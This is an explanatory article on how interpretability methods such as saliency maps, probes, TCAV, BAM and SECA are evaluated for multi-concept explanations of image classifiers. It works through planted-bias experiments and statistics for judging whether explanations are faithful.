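# Evaluating multi-concept explanations of neural networks when no ground truth exists

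## What a multi-concept explanation claims, and why it is hard to check

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. In an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixels and the output is a score for each class, such as "ambulance" or "van". Engineers can read every weight, but no weight is named "wheel" or "sky", so reading them does not reveal which properties of a picture affect the scores. Researchers in interpretability, also known as explainable AI, develop methods to identify these properties. Some methods produce a multi-concept explanation, which is a statement of the human-recognisable properties a network relies on and how they combine. Such a statement is hard to verify because nobody has a correct answer to compare it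 with.

*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a classifier that separates ambulances from moving vans. An auditor wants to know whether the classifier relies on the cross sign and the flashing light, or on the blue sky behind the vehicle. If photographers mostly shot ambulances on clear days, relying on either could give high accuracy on test photographs, but only a classifier that relied on the sign and light would still recognize an ambulance parked in a garage. Blue sky would then be a shortcut, a concept that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

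A concept is a human-recognisable property of an input, such as an object, a part, a colour or, in text, a topic. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) concede in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that the term is not easy to define precisely, and most work uses it without a precise definition. Balayn and colleagues use nouns for things ("cross sign") and adjectives for their attributes ("red"), and record each as present in or absent from an image.

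A multi-concept question can be about a logical combination of concepts or about their relative importance. An auditor asking the first kind might test whether "orange stripe AND light AND NOT chassis" is associated with the ambulance label. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the second kind, in which a weighted sum of 37 concepts explains a scene classifier's output "bedroom", with weights of 4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table, 1.3 for sky, and so on down to −0.1 for flower. These are different claims about the network, because a cross sign adds the same amount to a weighted sum whatever else is in the picture, but under "cross sign AND flashing light" it adds nothing unless the light is there too.

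An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes (Balayn and colleagues call this fidelity). A plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, "cross sign and flashing light" sounds right to anyone who has seen an ambulance, whatever the network computes. A false positive is a concept that the explanation lists as important but the model does not depend on.

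### The main methods

Saliency maps are the oldest of the tools that matter here. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the fact that a complicated function is roughly linear close to any one point. Near a given image, the class score is approximately w · I + b, where I is the list of pixel values and w is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel value. The map shows the size of each entry of w, taking the largest value across the colour channels, so a bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network and requires no labels beyond the class. However, the map doesn't identify concepts. A bright patch on the side of an ambulance might mean the cross, the colour red or the door panel, and a person has to decide which.

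Linear probes examine the inside of the network instead. As an image passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), on each layer's activations h, without changing the network. Their probes predicted the image's class, but they noted that any other label would work, so a probe can test whether a layer carries information about flashing lights. Probes are now also used on language models. *LPASS* (2025) describes placing them after each layer to predict, for instance, the number of lines in a piece of code. Probe accuracy needs careful interpretation, because even an untrained layer can improve it. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights reduced the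 probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Concept activation vectors, or CAVs, turn a probe into a test of influence. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, objected to saliency maps on two counts: each map covers one picture, and the user cannot choose which concept to ask about. In their method the user collects example images of a concept, say striped things, along with random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations at some layer, and the CAV is the direction v perpendicular to the boundary between them. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on image x, and h for the rest of the network, from those activations to the score for the class of interest. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is then the directional derivative

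S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

which is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move a little way in the concept's direction. To get from single images to a whole class, Kim and colleagues count how often this is positive:

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images).

If 80 of 100 ambulance photographs have a positive derivative for "cross sign", the score is 0.8. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Because the formula uses only the sign of S(x), a weak sensitivity counts as much as a strong one, and TCAV scores don't measure each concept's share of the decision. If "cross sign" and "flashing light" both score 0.9, the auditor can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

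TCAV users choose both the concepts and the example images, so a concept they don't think of, such as blue sky, goes untested. Ghorbani and colleagues tried to remove this dependence on the user with ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). ACE cuts about fifty images of a class into segments at three resolutions to help capture textures, parts and whole objects. It passes each segment through a network, groups segments with similar activations, discards the outliers, and computes a TCAV score for each group. The result is a ranked set of unnamed image fragments. When thirty people described such groups in a single word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym of it.

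How often a concept appears in images of a class does not show how much a network depends on it. Applied to a standard network, ACE ranked the lettering on police vans as important and the asphalt under them as unimportant, although asphalt appears in almost every police-van picture. Asphalt presumably lies under most other vehicles in the dataset too, so it does little to distinguish police vans. For basketball, ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept, ahead of the ball. Jerseys were also nearly always present, appearing in 48 of the 50 training images that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected.

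### Three things called ground truth

Researchers use "ground truth" for at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Concept labels, such as marks showing which images contain a cross sign, are the most tangible candidate for ground truth, and papers often call them that. Concept-based methods need them because they compute explanations on an audit set, a collection of concept-labelled data that is usually separate from the training data. But the labels only describe the images, so correct labels do not guarantee a correct explanation, or even a stable one. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier by the same method with two different labelled datasets. The explanation for the class "hockey arena" used the concepts grandstand, goal and ice rink with one dataset, and plaything and road with the other. CAVs also depended on the dataset.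 For 32 concepts, the vectors learned from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, which means they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other.

The association between concepts and class labels is also a fact that doesn't depend on the network. If blue sky appears in 90% of ambulance images and 20% of van images, that is true whether or not anyone trains a classifier.

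An auditor wants to know which concepts the model actually relies on, meaning those that would change its output if they changed. From here on, "ground truth" refers only to this reliance.

An example from health data separates the three, because its model is simple enough to read. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. They gave it age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The records of body mass index may be accurate, and the index correlates with the features the model uses, but the model doesn't rely on it at all because it isn't in the formula. When Chen and colleagues explained the model with a method that breaks the correlations between features, body mass index got no credit, while a method that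 preserves them gave it some and reduced the credit given to the features in the model.

Chen and colleagues do not always regard the second result as an error. They describe a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. An applicant refused a loan needs to know what the bank's formula responds to, whereas a biologist searching for genes behind a drug response wants to learn about the biology and cares little about any particular fitted model. Crediting an unused feature can even be informative if it reveals that a model relies on proxies for a sensitive attribute its builders deliberately excluded. That seems right, but the ambulance auditor is asking about the model, and for that question body mass index is a false positive.

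A concept can also be present inside a neural network and play no part in its decisions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet probes, in this case small non-linear networks, recovered the tense of new sentences from the models' internal representations with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Results were nearly identical for models trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word representations that the models started with. When random ones replaced them in models trained on the ordinary mixed-tense data, probe accuracy for the simplest model fell from 84% to 60%. A successful probe for "flashing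 light" in the ambulance classifier would thus show that the information is available at that layer, but not whether later layers use it.

### Why several concepts are harder than one

These problems already arise with a single concept, and adding concepts makes them worse, most obviously because the number of possible rules grows so quickly. Balayn and colleagues had 78 visual elements and 300 annotated images in one of their tasks. Seventy-eight concepts form 3,003 pairs. If a rule can either require or forbid each concept, there are 12,012 two-concept rules and more than 600,000 three-concept rules. An analyst who tested all the two-concept rules at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about 600 to pass by chance, even if none were related to the classifier's output.

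The practical remedy is to search selectively. The system of Balayn and colleagues first keeps the concepts that are individually significant, then pairs them, and leaves longer combinations to rule-mining algorithms and decision trees. This is sensible, but it can miss concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a model whose output is the exclusive-or of several coin-flip features. Someone who knows all the features but one can only guess the output. With two concepts, such a classifier would output "ambulance" when an image contains a cross sign or a flashing light but not both. If each concept occurs independently in half the images, neither is individually associated with the output, and a search that begins with single concepts discards both. Real classifiers may rarely learn an exclusive-or,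 but milder interactions could also be missed, and nobody can say in advance how common those are in a given network.

Correlated concepts also make an explanation hard to check. Suppose every vehicle in the audit set has either both a cross sign and a flashing light or neither. The rules "cross sign", "flashing light", "cross sign AND flashing light" and "cross sign OR flashing light" then give the same output on every image, so no statistic that uses only concept labels and outputs can distinguish them. Looking inside the network does not easily solve this. If all the example photographs of flashing lights also contain crosses, the CAV for "flashing light" will probably point partly towards crosses. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular. They address this by training one concept directly against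 another, which compares the two but does not show whether either matters at all.

Separating the four rules would take pictures of crosses without lights and of lights without crosses, which correlated data lacks. Balayn and colleagues say a CAV needs 50 to 150 example images. They consider this sometimes infeasible for a combination, because every image has to show the whole combination cleanly, for instance an ambulance with a cross sign and no sky behind it. Their figure may be high. Kim and colleagues got usable results from 30 pictures per concept, and Ghorbani and colleagues say that 10 to 20 are enough. Even ten images are hard to find when the combination hardly ever occurs.

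In 2021 Balayn and colleagues reported that no benchmark existed for interpretability methods on multi-concept questions, and they named the lack of an exact ground truth as a limitation of their own evaluation. Researchers have dealt with this lack in four ways. The first is to bias the training data by linking a concept to a label, so that the network will rely on the link, and then test whether the explanation includes that link. Kim and colleagues did this with captions written into photographs, and Balayn and colleagues did it with date stamps. The second is to generate the data from scratch, so that the value of every concept in every input is known. The third is to change one concept while holding everything else fixed and measure how much the output changes. The fourth is to use no reference answer and score an explanation on its own properties, such as how much of the network's accuracy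 remains when only the explanation's concepts are available.

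## Planting a bias in the training data

An auditor who already suspects that the ambulance classifier relies on blue sky can test this without an explanation method, by repainting the sky in a few hundred photographs and counting how often the output changes. Explanation methods are for finding shortcuts nobody has thought of, which makes the methods hard to test. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. More of the centre's patients have cancer, and the centre also stamps the time in the corner of its images, so the timestamp predicts the label. If a saliency map of this detector highlights only tissue, either the detector doesn't use the timestamp or the map has missed it, and someone who doesn't know about the timestamp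 can't tell which. Natural data therefore can't show whether a method finds the shortcuts it should, because nobody knows what those shortcuts are.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by adding the timestamp herself. If she stamps the cancer images and then checks that the detector's accuracy depends on the stamp, she knows one thing the detector relies on without having used any explanation method. She doesn't know everything it relies on, but this one fact is enough to reveal an error in an explanation method. Analytical chemists check their instruments similarly, by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and seeing whether the reading rises by that amount.

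Zhou and colleagues used bird photographs to test five methods this way. They assigned the labels at random and then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to the images of one class, so that a network could reach high accuracy only by using the artefact. Because they had planted it, they knew that nearly all the credit in a high-accuracy network's saliency map should fall on the region the artefact could alter. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, which divides credit among parts of the image by a rule from game theory, put 69% of its credit there on average when the region covered 40% of the image.

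### The recipe

For ambulances and vans, a planted-bias test might go like this.

1. Choose a concept that is easy to add or leave out, such as a yellow sticker.
2. Tie it to a class, for instance by pasting the sticker onto 95% of the ambulances and 5% of the vans.
3. Train a classifier on the altered photographs.
4. Confirm the reliance. Paste stickers onto new photographs of vans and count how many of them the classifier now labels "ambulance".
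5. Run the explanation method on the classifier.
6. Compare the explanation with the result of the sticker test.

Most experimenters vary how strongly the shortcut is correlated with the class. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a dataset of clothing items on photographic backgrounds, where the shortcut is a coloured patch, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matches the class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. With ten classes, a random shortcut would match 10% of the time, so even the weakest setting makes the shortcut a strong predictor of the class. A faithful explanation method should assign the shortcut more importance as the network relies on it more, which is a more demanding requirement than detecting it once.

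To confirm that the network relies on the concept, the experimenter has to separate the concept from its class, for example by showing the concept alone. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained a network on birds against skies and dogs against bamboo forest, then tested it on the backgrounds without the animals. The network told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy, so the backgrounds were sufficient for it, although this doesn't prove that it made no use of the animals.

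Another option is to put the concept on the wrong class at test time. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a small patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in the training data, then tested the model on ships with the same patch. As the share grew, accuracy fell both on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. The explanation method being tested attributes a prediction to regions of the training images, and the fraction of attribution that fell on the patch also rose with the share.

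The final comparison needs a control. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reports tests with concepts that occur naturally in photographs, such as dogs with snow or dogs with chairs, and counts how often the planted concept was among the method's top three. The rate was 98% for chairs and 100% for snow, cars and horses. In the control condition it was 0% for chairs, snow and cars but 50% for horses, so finding "horse" is much weaker evidence than finding "snow". A univariate version of the method, which handles one concept at a time, put chairs in its top three only 36% of the time.

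### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from the team that introduced TCAV. Kim, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *TCAV*, took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote captions into them. A noise parameter p sets how often the caption is wrong. At p = 0 every picture of a cab carries the word "cab", and at p = 0.3 each picture has a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead. (Kim and colleagues introduce p as the chance that caption and class agree, but their examples fit only the opposite reading. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), defines p as the chance of disagreement.)

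Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise. Each network could have learned to classify by the picture, the caption or both, and the noise level doesn't show which. So they tested the networks on images without captions. A network's accuracy should stay high if it had learned to use the picture and fall if it had learned to use the caption. They call the result an approximated ground truth.

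Kim and colleagues used the images of each class as TCAV's examples of the picture concept. For the caption concept, they used captioned images with all the pixels outside the caption randomly shuffled, so that only the caption was recognisable.

For cabs, the accuracy results indicated that all four networks used the picture more than the caption, regardless of the noise in the captions, and the TCAV score for the picture was also high. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture. Accuracy on images without captions rose with the noise, as expected if unreliable captions make a network rely more on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture rose too. Kim and colleagues describe the match between the TCAV scores and accuracy as close but give no statistic for it.

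The cab results show why the check on captionless images matters. The network trained with perfect captions (p = 0) relied more on the picture of the cab than on the caption, even though the caption predicted the class perfectly and the textbook calls a low-noise caption a feature the model "cannot resist looking at". If Kim and colleagues had assumed that a perfect link produces reliance, they would have judged TCAV's correct answer to be wrong.

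They also tested whether 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could get the same information from saliency maps. The study covered two of the four noise levels (0% and 100%) and two kinds of map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, both of which average the gradient over many altered copies of an image. Each worker saw maps from a single network and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and then rated their own confidence on a five-point scale.

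The maps communicated the more important concept correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, workers' ratings of the two concepts either did not differ significantly or favoured the wrong one. With the cabs, for example, workers who saw maps from the 0% noise network rated the caption as more important, although the network relied more on the picture. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two kinds of map conveyed the correct answer, the other did not, so an auditor could not have solved the problem by always using the better kind.

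This is a poor result for saliency maps as people read them, but the two methods were tested differently. Kim and colleagues compared TCAV scores directly with the accuracy results, whereas people had to interpret the saliency maps. In their account of the experiment, Yeh and colleagues write that people given TCAV scores were almost always right, but the study that Kim and colleagues describe had no such condition. A fairer comparison would compute how much credit each map gives to the caption and how much to the rest of the image.

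TCAV had another advantage here, because captions with shuffled surroundings are unusually clean examples of a concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that with ordinary photographs, CAVs often separate concept images from other images accurately while relying heavily on features that only co-occur with the concept.

Knowing which of two concepts scores higher also doesn't show whether the lower one deserves any credit. *Best of both worlds* (2021) gives a simple example in which the lower one deserved none. A small network learned to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones with 100% test accuracy. The bars were red or green, and colour had nothing to do with the label. TCAV's test still counted colour as significant in two of the network's three layers. The network was less sensitive to colour than to orientation, but TCAV scores use only the sign of each sensitivity. Comparing two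 concepts can easily miss a false positive like this.

Variants of the caption experiment are now routine. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) calls this kind of test common evaluation practice and includes one with cars, planes and two small tags. The new method and the others in the comparison all gave one tag less importance as its link to the car class weakened across three networks. When every method passes, the test shows that they all respond to a strong planted cue, but it can't rank them.

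### Objects pasted into scenes

In *BIM*, Yang and Kim (2019) evaluated explanations with calculations instead of human readers and focused mainly on false positives. For their framework, which they later renamed BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), they cut objects such as dogs out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into photographs of scenes such as a bamboo forest. Ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene gave 100,000 images, each with one correct label for the object and another for the scene. Every kind of object appears equally often in every kind of scene, so knowing the object doesn't help in guessing the scene.

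Yang and Kim then trained two networks on the same images. The object network, f_o, learned the object labels, and the scene network, f_s, learned the scene labels. To confirm that f_o relied on the objects and f_s on the scenery, they removed the other part of each image. The scene network classified 94.0% of test images correctly with the objects present and 93.6% with them removed. The object network's accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.1% when grey pixels replaced the scenery. When only the part that should be irrelevant to the label remained, accuracy fell to 9.8% and 9.7%, about the rate of random guessing among ten classes.

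Yang and Kim also built a graded version, in which dogs appear in anywhere from one to all ten of the scene classes. When dogs appear only in bamboo forests, a dog is excellent evidence of bamboo, and removing the dogs at test time cut the accuracy of a network trained on this version from 97% to 78% on bamboo forests. When dogs appear in all ten classes, they are useless as evidence. Yang and Kim trained ten networks along this range and used each network's drop in accuracy as the reference for how much dogs mattered to it.

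To turn a saliency map into a score for a concept, they average the map's values over the pixels that the concept occupies:

g(f, x) = (sum of map values inside the object's outline) / (number of pixels inside the outline),

where f is the network and x the image. G(f) is the average of g over the images that f classifies correctly. They define three measures from these quantities.

**Model contrast score.** One could simply check that the dog gets little credit from the scene network, but a useless method that outputs zero for every pixel would pass. Yang and Kim therefore take the difference between two networks:

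MCS = G(f₁) − G(f₂),

where the dog matters to f₁ and does not matter to f₂. In the main comparison these are the object network and the scene network. For TCAV, the score is the difference between the two networks' TCAV scores for "dog". Over 10,000 images, TCAV and Grad-CAM did well. (Grad-CAM draws a map from the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.) In the graded version, TCAV's contrast scores correlated most strongly with the drop in accuracy, and Grad-CAM came a close second. The other methods changed much less from network to network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, hardly changed at all, and the edges of the dog stayed visible throughout.

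**Input dependence rate.** This measure keeps to the scene network and compares each image with the same scene before the dog went in. The dog's pixels should get less credit than the scenery they cover, because only the scenery is evidence:

IDR = share of images with g(f_s, x with dog) < g(f_s, x without dog).

One minus this rate is the share of images in which a map would wrongly draw attention to the dog. A random region would score 50%. Grad-CAM did best, followed closely by the plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, which needs the least computation.

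**Input independence rate.** Here Yang and Kim construct, for a given network and image, a patch δ that people can recognise as a dog but that barely changes the network's output. They start from a picture of a dog and adjust its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − η‖δ‖² + R.

The first term keeps the output steady, the second stops the patch from shrinking to nothing, and R keeps the pixel values in range and the changes inside the patch. Since the output has hardly moved, they reason, the explanation shouldn't move either:

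IIR = share of images with |g(f, x + δ) − g(f, x)| / g(f, x) < t.

They set t at 10% because they judged by eye that larger changes are visible in most maps. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient wrongly marked the patch as important in over 80% of the images. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values are especially prone to this error, since the multiplication carries any visible change in the image directly into the map. This measure needs no planted bias and works on any network whose gradients are available.

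The input independence result may be a little harsh, because a steady output doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the patch. The optimisation could balance pixels that raise a score against pixels that lower it. Yang and Kim count only positive credit, so a map could highlight the patch under their measure without being wrong. The contrast score avoids this problem because separate accuracy tests establish which concept each network relies on.

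The measures also rank the methods differently. The plain gradient, for example, does well on both input measures but poorly on model contrast. Yang and Kim conclude that the right method depends on which mistake a user most needs to avoid, and it would be hard to produce a single ranking from their results.

### The same images with a different model

The pairing of networks is the most useful idea in BAM. Suppose the test used only one biased network, which relied on dogs. Dogs are conspicuous in pictures, so a method that highlights whatever is conspicuous would get a perfect score, even if its maps had nothing to do with the network. Adding the scene network reveals this failure. Both networks receive the same images, so a method whose output depends only on the image gives both the same map. G(f_o) and G(f_s) are then equal when averaged over the same images, and the contrast score is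 zero.

To test explanations of ambulance classification, an auditor could label every photograph by vehicle and by weather, then train a separate network on each set of labels. If a method rates "cross sign" as important for both networks, its explanation reflects what is in the photographs rather than what each network uses to classify them.

An older check randomises a network's weights and tests whether the explanation changes. That also catches methods that don't depend on the network, but it compares a working network with a useless one. In BAM, both networks start from the same pretrained weights, differ only in the labels used in the final training, and end up more than 90% accurate. Yang and Kim reasonably call this a harder test.

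The caption experiment is somewhat similar, since it compares four networks. However, the captions in their training data also differ, and the experimenter can only estimate afterwards how far each network came to depend on them. In BAM's main comparison, the irrelevant half of the image carries no information about the label, so a network gains nothing by using it. The graded version is more open to dispute. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could always recognise the scene from the background alone, however closely the dog correlates with the scene. The fall from 97% to 78% is evidence that this network did not rely on the background alone.

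### What a ranking leaves out

Both experiments compare the importance of one concept with that of another, or the importance of one concept across several networks. Neither tests how concepts combine, and the caption-free accuracy test can mislead about this. If a network outputs "cucumber" when it detects a cucumber OR the word "cucumber", its accuracy stays high without captions, so the approximated ground truth is that it relies on the picture, as for a network that never uses captions. A network that requires the picture AND the word would fail without captions, and the test would wrongly suggest that it relies only on the caption. Also testing captions without pictures would separate these cases, because the OR network would pass both tests and the AND network would fail both. But TCAV returns separate scores for the picture and the caption, which can't show whether the network combines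 them with AND or OR.

BAM's main comparison avoids the issue by design, since only half of each image matters to each network. In the graded version, a dog and a bamboo background can both count towards "bamboo forest". Pasting dogs into other scenes and recording the network's output could show whether a dog raises the "bamboo forest" score in any scene or only when there is some bamboo behind it, but the contrast score covers only the credit inside the dog's outline. The two input measures don't apply to TCAV, because they need an explanation for each image and TCAV gives one for a whole class. Yang and Kim leave false negatives, the important concepts that a method misses, to future work.

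To test a multi-concept explanation, experimenters need a reference answer that involves several concepts at once and a method whose output they can compare with it. Balayn and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind two years after BAM.

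## The first planted-bias tests for multi-concept questions

To plant a bias that involves several concepts, an experimenter has to make the label depend on a combination of them, so that a network can't do well by using one concept alone. Balayn and colleagues did this by printing dates, times and city names on photographs of pedestrians. They wanted to test their method, SECA (SEmantic Concept extraction and Analysis), whose explanations can contain AND, OR and NOT. An earlier version of the method comes from *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (2020), the master's thesis of Panagiotis Soilis, the SECA paper's second author. The thesis includes details that the paper leaves out, a few of which change how the results look.

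### From saliency maps to a table of concepts

SECA starts from a trained classifier and a sample of images, and converts saliency maps into a table that ordinary statistics can handle.

1. Compute a SmoothGrad saliency map for each image in the sample.
2. Show the images and maps to people. They draw a box around each highlighted thing, name it in one word and add attributes such as colour or texture. A highlighted blue cross on an ambulance becomes "cross" with the attribute "blue".
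3. Merge different words for the same thing. Software corrects the spelling and groups words with similar meanings, such as "belly" and "stomach".
4. Build a table with one row per image and one column per concept, with a 1 wherever the annotators recorded the concept. Things, attributes and pairings of the two have separate columns, so an orange cross counts towards "cross", "orange" and "orange cross".
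5. Test which columns are associated with the network's output.

Kim and colleagues had found that people who looked at SmoothGrad maps could not reliably tell which concept a network used. SECA's annotators only have to name what they see, and the conclusion comes from counts over hundreds of images.

The main tool for the last step is the chi-square test. It compares the number of images observed in each cell of a cross-table (concept recorded or not, output "ambulance" or "van") with the number expected if concept and output were unrelated:

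χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

SECA keeps the concepts with a p-value below 0.05 and measures the strength of each association with Cramér's V:

V = √( χ² / (N · min(r − 1, c − 1)) ),

where N is the number of images, r the number of possible outputs and c the number of values the concept can take. A concept is either recorded or not, so c is 2, the minimum is 1, and V is simply √(χ²/N). It runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). V has no sign. A value of 0.9 for "cross" could mean that crosses go with ambulances or that they go with vans, and the analyst has to look at the frequencies to find out which.

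SECA also offers two tools for longer combinations. Association rule mining searches for rules such as "orange stripe AND black tyre → ambulance" and ranks them by lift, how many times more common the class is among images that meet the rule's conditions than among all images. A decision tree learns to predict the network's output from the table, and each branch is a rule made of ANDs and NOTs.

Soilis found both tools less useful than the chi-square tests. With two equally common classes, the highest possible lift is 2, and even a rare concept reaches it if it occurs in only one class. In one test, the annotators recorded "white year" 74 times for women and, by mistake, once for men. That error lowered its lift to 1.97 and ranked it eleventh, behind ten rules tied at 2. The trees overfitted because the tables had dozens of columns and only 300 rows.

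### The biased datasets

The photographs come from PA-100K, a collection of 100,000 images of pedestrians from street surveillance cameras, and the task is to classify each pedestrian as male or female. Soilis kept the 49,302 images that were wide enough and cropped them to 75 by 75 pixels, showing the head and upper body. The team then made five biased versions:

- **D1 (date).** Women's images carry a date, men's images a date and a time.
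- **D2 (colour).** Women's images carry a white date, men's images a yellow one.
- **D3 (date and city).** Half the women's images carry a date alone and half carry a date, a time and a city name. Half the men's images carry a date and a time, and half carry a date and a city name.
- **D4 (coloured date).** Half the women's images carry a white date and half a yellow date and time. Half the men's images carry a yellow date and half a white date and time.
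- **D5 (orientation).** There is no text. The team selected photographs so that every man faces the camera and every woman faces away from it.

Yang and Kim's BAM was the obvious alternative, but Soilis points out that it can test only for single concepts.

The team fine-tuned Inception V3, a standard image network, for each version. Balayn and colleagues took a training accuracy close to 100% as a sign that the network had learned the bias. Accuracy alone doesn't prove that a network relies on the bias, but Soilis reports test accuracy of at least 98.98% for each of the four stamped datasets, compared with 76.25% for a network trained on the photographs without stamps. Something about the stamps must account for most of that gap.

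D3 and D4 are the most valuable of the five. A network that used only the colour of the stamp in D4, or only whether the stamp included a time, would do no better than guessing, so high accuracy on D4 is evidence that the network combines the two. No earlier planted-bias test had required a network to combine concepts.

### A combination that single concepts don't reveal

Suppose an audit set contains 200 images from D4, 50 of each kind.

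| Stamp | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White date | 50 | 0 |
| Yellow date and time | 50 | 0 |
| Yellow date | 0 | 50 |
| White date and time | 0 | 50 |

White text appears on 50 women's images and 50 men's images, exactly the numbers expected if colour and sex were unrelated, so χ² = 0 and V = 0. The same is true of "minute", which appears on 50 images of each sex. The label in D4 is thus an exclusive-or of colour and time, like the example from Yeh and colleagues.

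"White AND minute" appears on 50 men's images and no women's images. If it were unrelated to sex, it would appear on 25 of each. Among the images without it there are 100 women and 50 men, where 75 of each would be expected. Therefore

χ² = 25²/25 + 25²/25 + 25²/75 + 25²/75 ≈ 66.7,

and V = √(66.7/200) ≈ 0.58. The value isn't 1 because the combination covers only half of the men. The other three combinations of colour and time also score 0.58. To reach 1, an explanation would have to state the whole rule, for instance that the network outputs "female" for "(white AND NOT minute) OR (yellow AND minute)".

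Balayn and colleagues report 0.60 for "yellow hour" and "yellow minute", 0.53 for "white minute" and 0.52 for "white hour", all close to the calculated values. SECA doesn't combine these pairs into the full rule. Users can enter a query with OR, but they have to think of the rule first.

### Results on the stamped images

The next table compares the reported scores with the scores the design would produce if annotators recorded every part of every stamp. The value for "city AND day" comes from Soilis, and the others appear in the paper.

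| Dataset | Concept | V implied by the design | V reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | hour | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| D1 | day | 0 | 0.24 |
| D2 | yellow | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| D2 | white | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| D3 | city AND hour | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| D3 | city AND day | 0 | 0.45 |
| D4 | yellow hour | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| D4 | white hour | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| D4 | yellow day AND yellow year | 0 | 0.37 |

Balayn and colleagues conclude that SECA identified all the biases they had planted. This is true in the sense that the planted concepts appear near the top of the lists. The strongest concept the paper reports for D3, at 0.50, is "NOT city AND NOT minute", which picks out the images of women that have only a date. The NOT operator matters here because two of the four groups in D3 differ from the others in having no city name.

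However, the team judged success by reading the lists and set no rule in advance for what would count as a failure. For example, it's unclear whether SECA got D2 exactly right, because the planted concept was the colour, but "yellow year" (0.96) ranked above "yellow" (0.94).

A stricter criterion would also have had to deal with false positives. Balayn and colleagues write that the few possibly irrelevant concepts in the output always scored below 0.2, and they treat anything below 0.2 as noise. Their example is "coat" in D3, with 0.19, which they attribute to coats being next to the text. But Soilis prints a longer list for D2, and "shirt" is tenth on it with a score of 0.62. Nobody planted a shirt. Perhaps the maps spilled over from the stamp onto the clothes behind it, or perhaps the network really did use shirts. Either way the score is well above the cut-off, and the paper's list for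 D2 doesn't include it. (The scores the two documents share for the stamped datasets are identical, so they probably describe the same runs. The paper gives the sample as 300 images per task, while Soilis says 200 for each stamped dataset.)

In D1's design, the men's images carry the time, but Balayn and colleagues mistakenly assign "hour" and "minute" to the female class when they discuss the results. Soilis assigns them to the male class, which fits the design. This mistake is easy to make with a statistic that has no sign, and an auditor could make it about a real network.

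The cut-off of 0.2 also excludes rare concepts. With two equally common classes, a concept that occurs in only one class must appear in about 8% of that class's images to reach 0.2. A sticker found on 5% of ambulances and no vans would score 0.16, so SECA's users would discard it as noise even if the network classified every vehicle with that sticker as an ambulance.

### How SECA found the pairs

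According to the paper, SECA pairs only concepts that are significant on their own. If D3 is balanced, a city name and a time each appear on half the images of each sex, so none of the relevant concepts would be significant alone. A search that works as described should therefore never pair them, yet the paper reports "city AND hour" at 0.45.

D4 doesn't raise this problem because the table has a column for pairs of a thing and its attribute, such as "yellow hour", before any test is run. "City AND hour" is different because it joins two separate things.

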